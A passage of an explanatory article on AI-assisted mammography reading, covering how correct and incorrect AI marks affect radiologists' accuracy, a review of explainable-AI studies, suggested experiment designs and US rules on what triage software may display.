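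False marks did less harm in the same experiment. On 14 examinations without cancer that the software had wrongly flagged, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. This may be partly because the marks came with scores, so a low score on a suspicious-looking area could reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did so with AI.

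Experience probably matters too, since Taib and colleagues' readers had a median of 14 years' experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how false AI marks affected readers of brain blood vessel scans. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without AI but 23.3% with the false marks. Very experienced readers called the same share unremarkable both times.

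In everyday screening, radiologists may trust marks too little. The trade publication DOTmed reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with about 55,000 women, radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate.

Missed cancers are therefore the larger worry. Suppose a system misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity for those cancers drops by 32 points. Overall sensitivity then falls by 3.2 points, so readers would have to gain about 3.6 points on the other 90% to make up for it. The higher detection rate in the MASAI trial suggests that AI-supported screening can achieve a net gain. But if a model that selects a fixed number of patches misses the cancer, it also highlights healthy tissue and may draw the radiologist's eyes away from the tumour.

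### How rarely researchers test explanations on readers

Pesapane and colleagues searched for studies of explainable AI for mammograms published between 2015 and January 2026, and included 14 in their review. Five judged the explanations only by whether they looked plausible, seven measured their quality on internal data, and two also tested them on data from elsewhere. None tested whether the explanations helped radiologists.

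The review's count of zero is slightly too low. Its search found only 54 records, and its final list omits at least two earlier mammography experiments with readers. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists classified 200 image crops of suspicious lesions and, as the title indicates, did better with explanations. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) varied how much explanation readers received for correct and incorrect suggestions. Both experiments were small, so the review's main point still holds.

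Results across medicine as a whole are mixed. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, covers 13 studies of whether explanations improve clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse.

None of the experiments described here gave doctors a strict rationale to help them make diagnoses. The highlighted regions came from radiologists, Grad-CAM or detection software. An experiment on rationales would need one control group that receives only the prediction and another that receives it with a plausible but randomly placed region. It should use the model's own errors and report results separately for correct predictions, false alarms and missed cancers, because an average could hide a loss like the one Taib and colleagues found.

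### What triage software may show in the United States

US regulation limits which products can show a region. Triage software, defined in 21 CFR 892.2080, notifies clinicians about images that may need urgent attention. It may not mark or highlight a location in the original image or direct the user's attention to one. It also may not remove examinations from the reading queue, so a system that spared radiologists from reading mammograms it classified as healthy would fall outside this category.

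A triage product could therefore use a rationale model internally, but it could not show the radiologist the selected patch. Showing it in a separate window would probably not get around the rule, since a cropped patch also directs attention to a place. A manufacturer that wanted to show rationales would have to apply under a category for software that detects or diagnoses findings, which requires evidence of how well readers perform with the software. That seems reasonable, because a visible mark affects both when and how a radiologist reads the image. Developers could still inspect the hidden patches, for example to check whether the model was selecting scanner labels.
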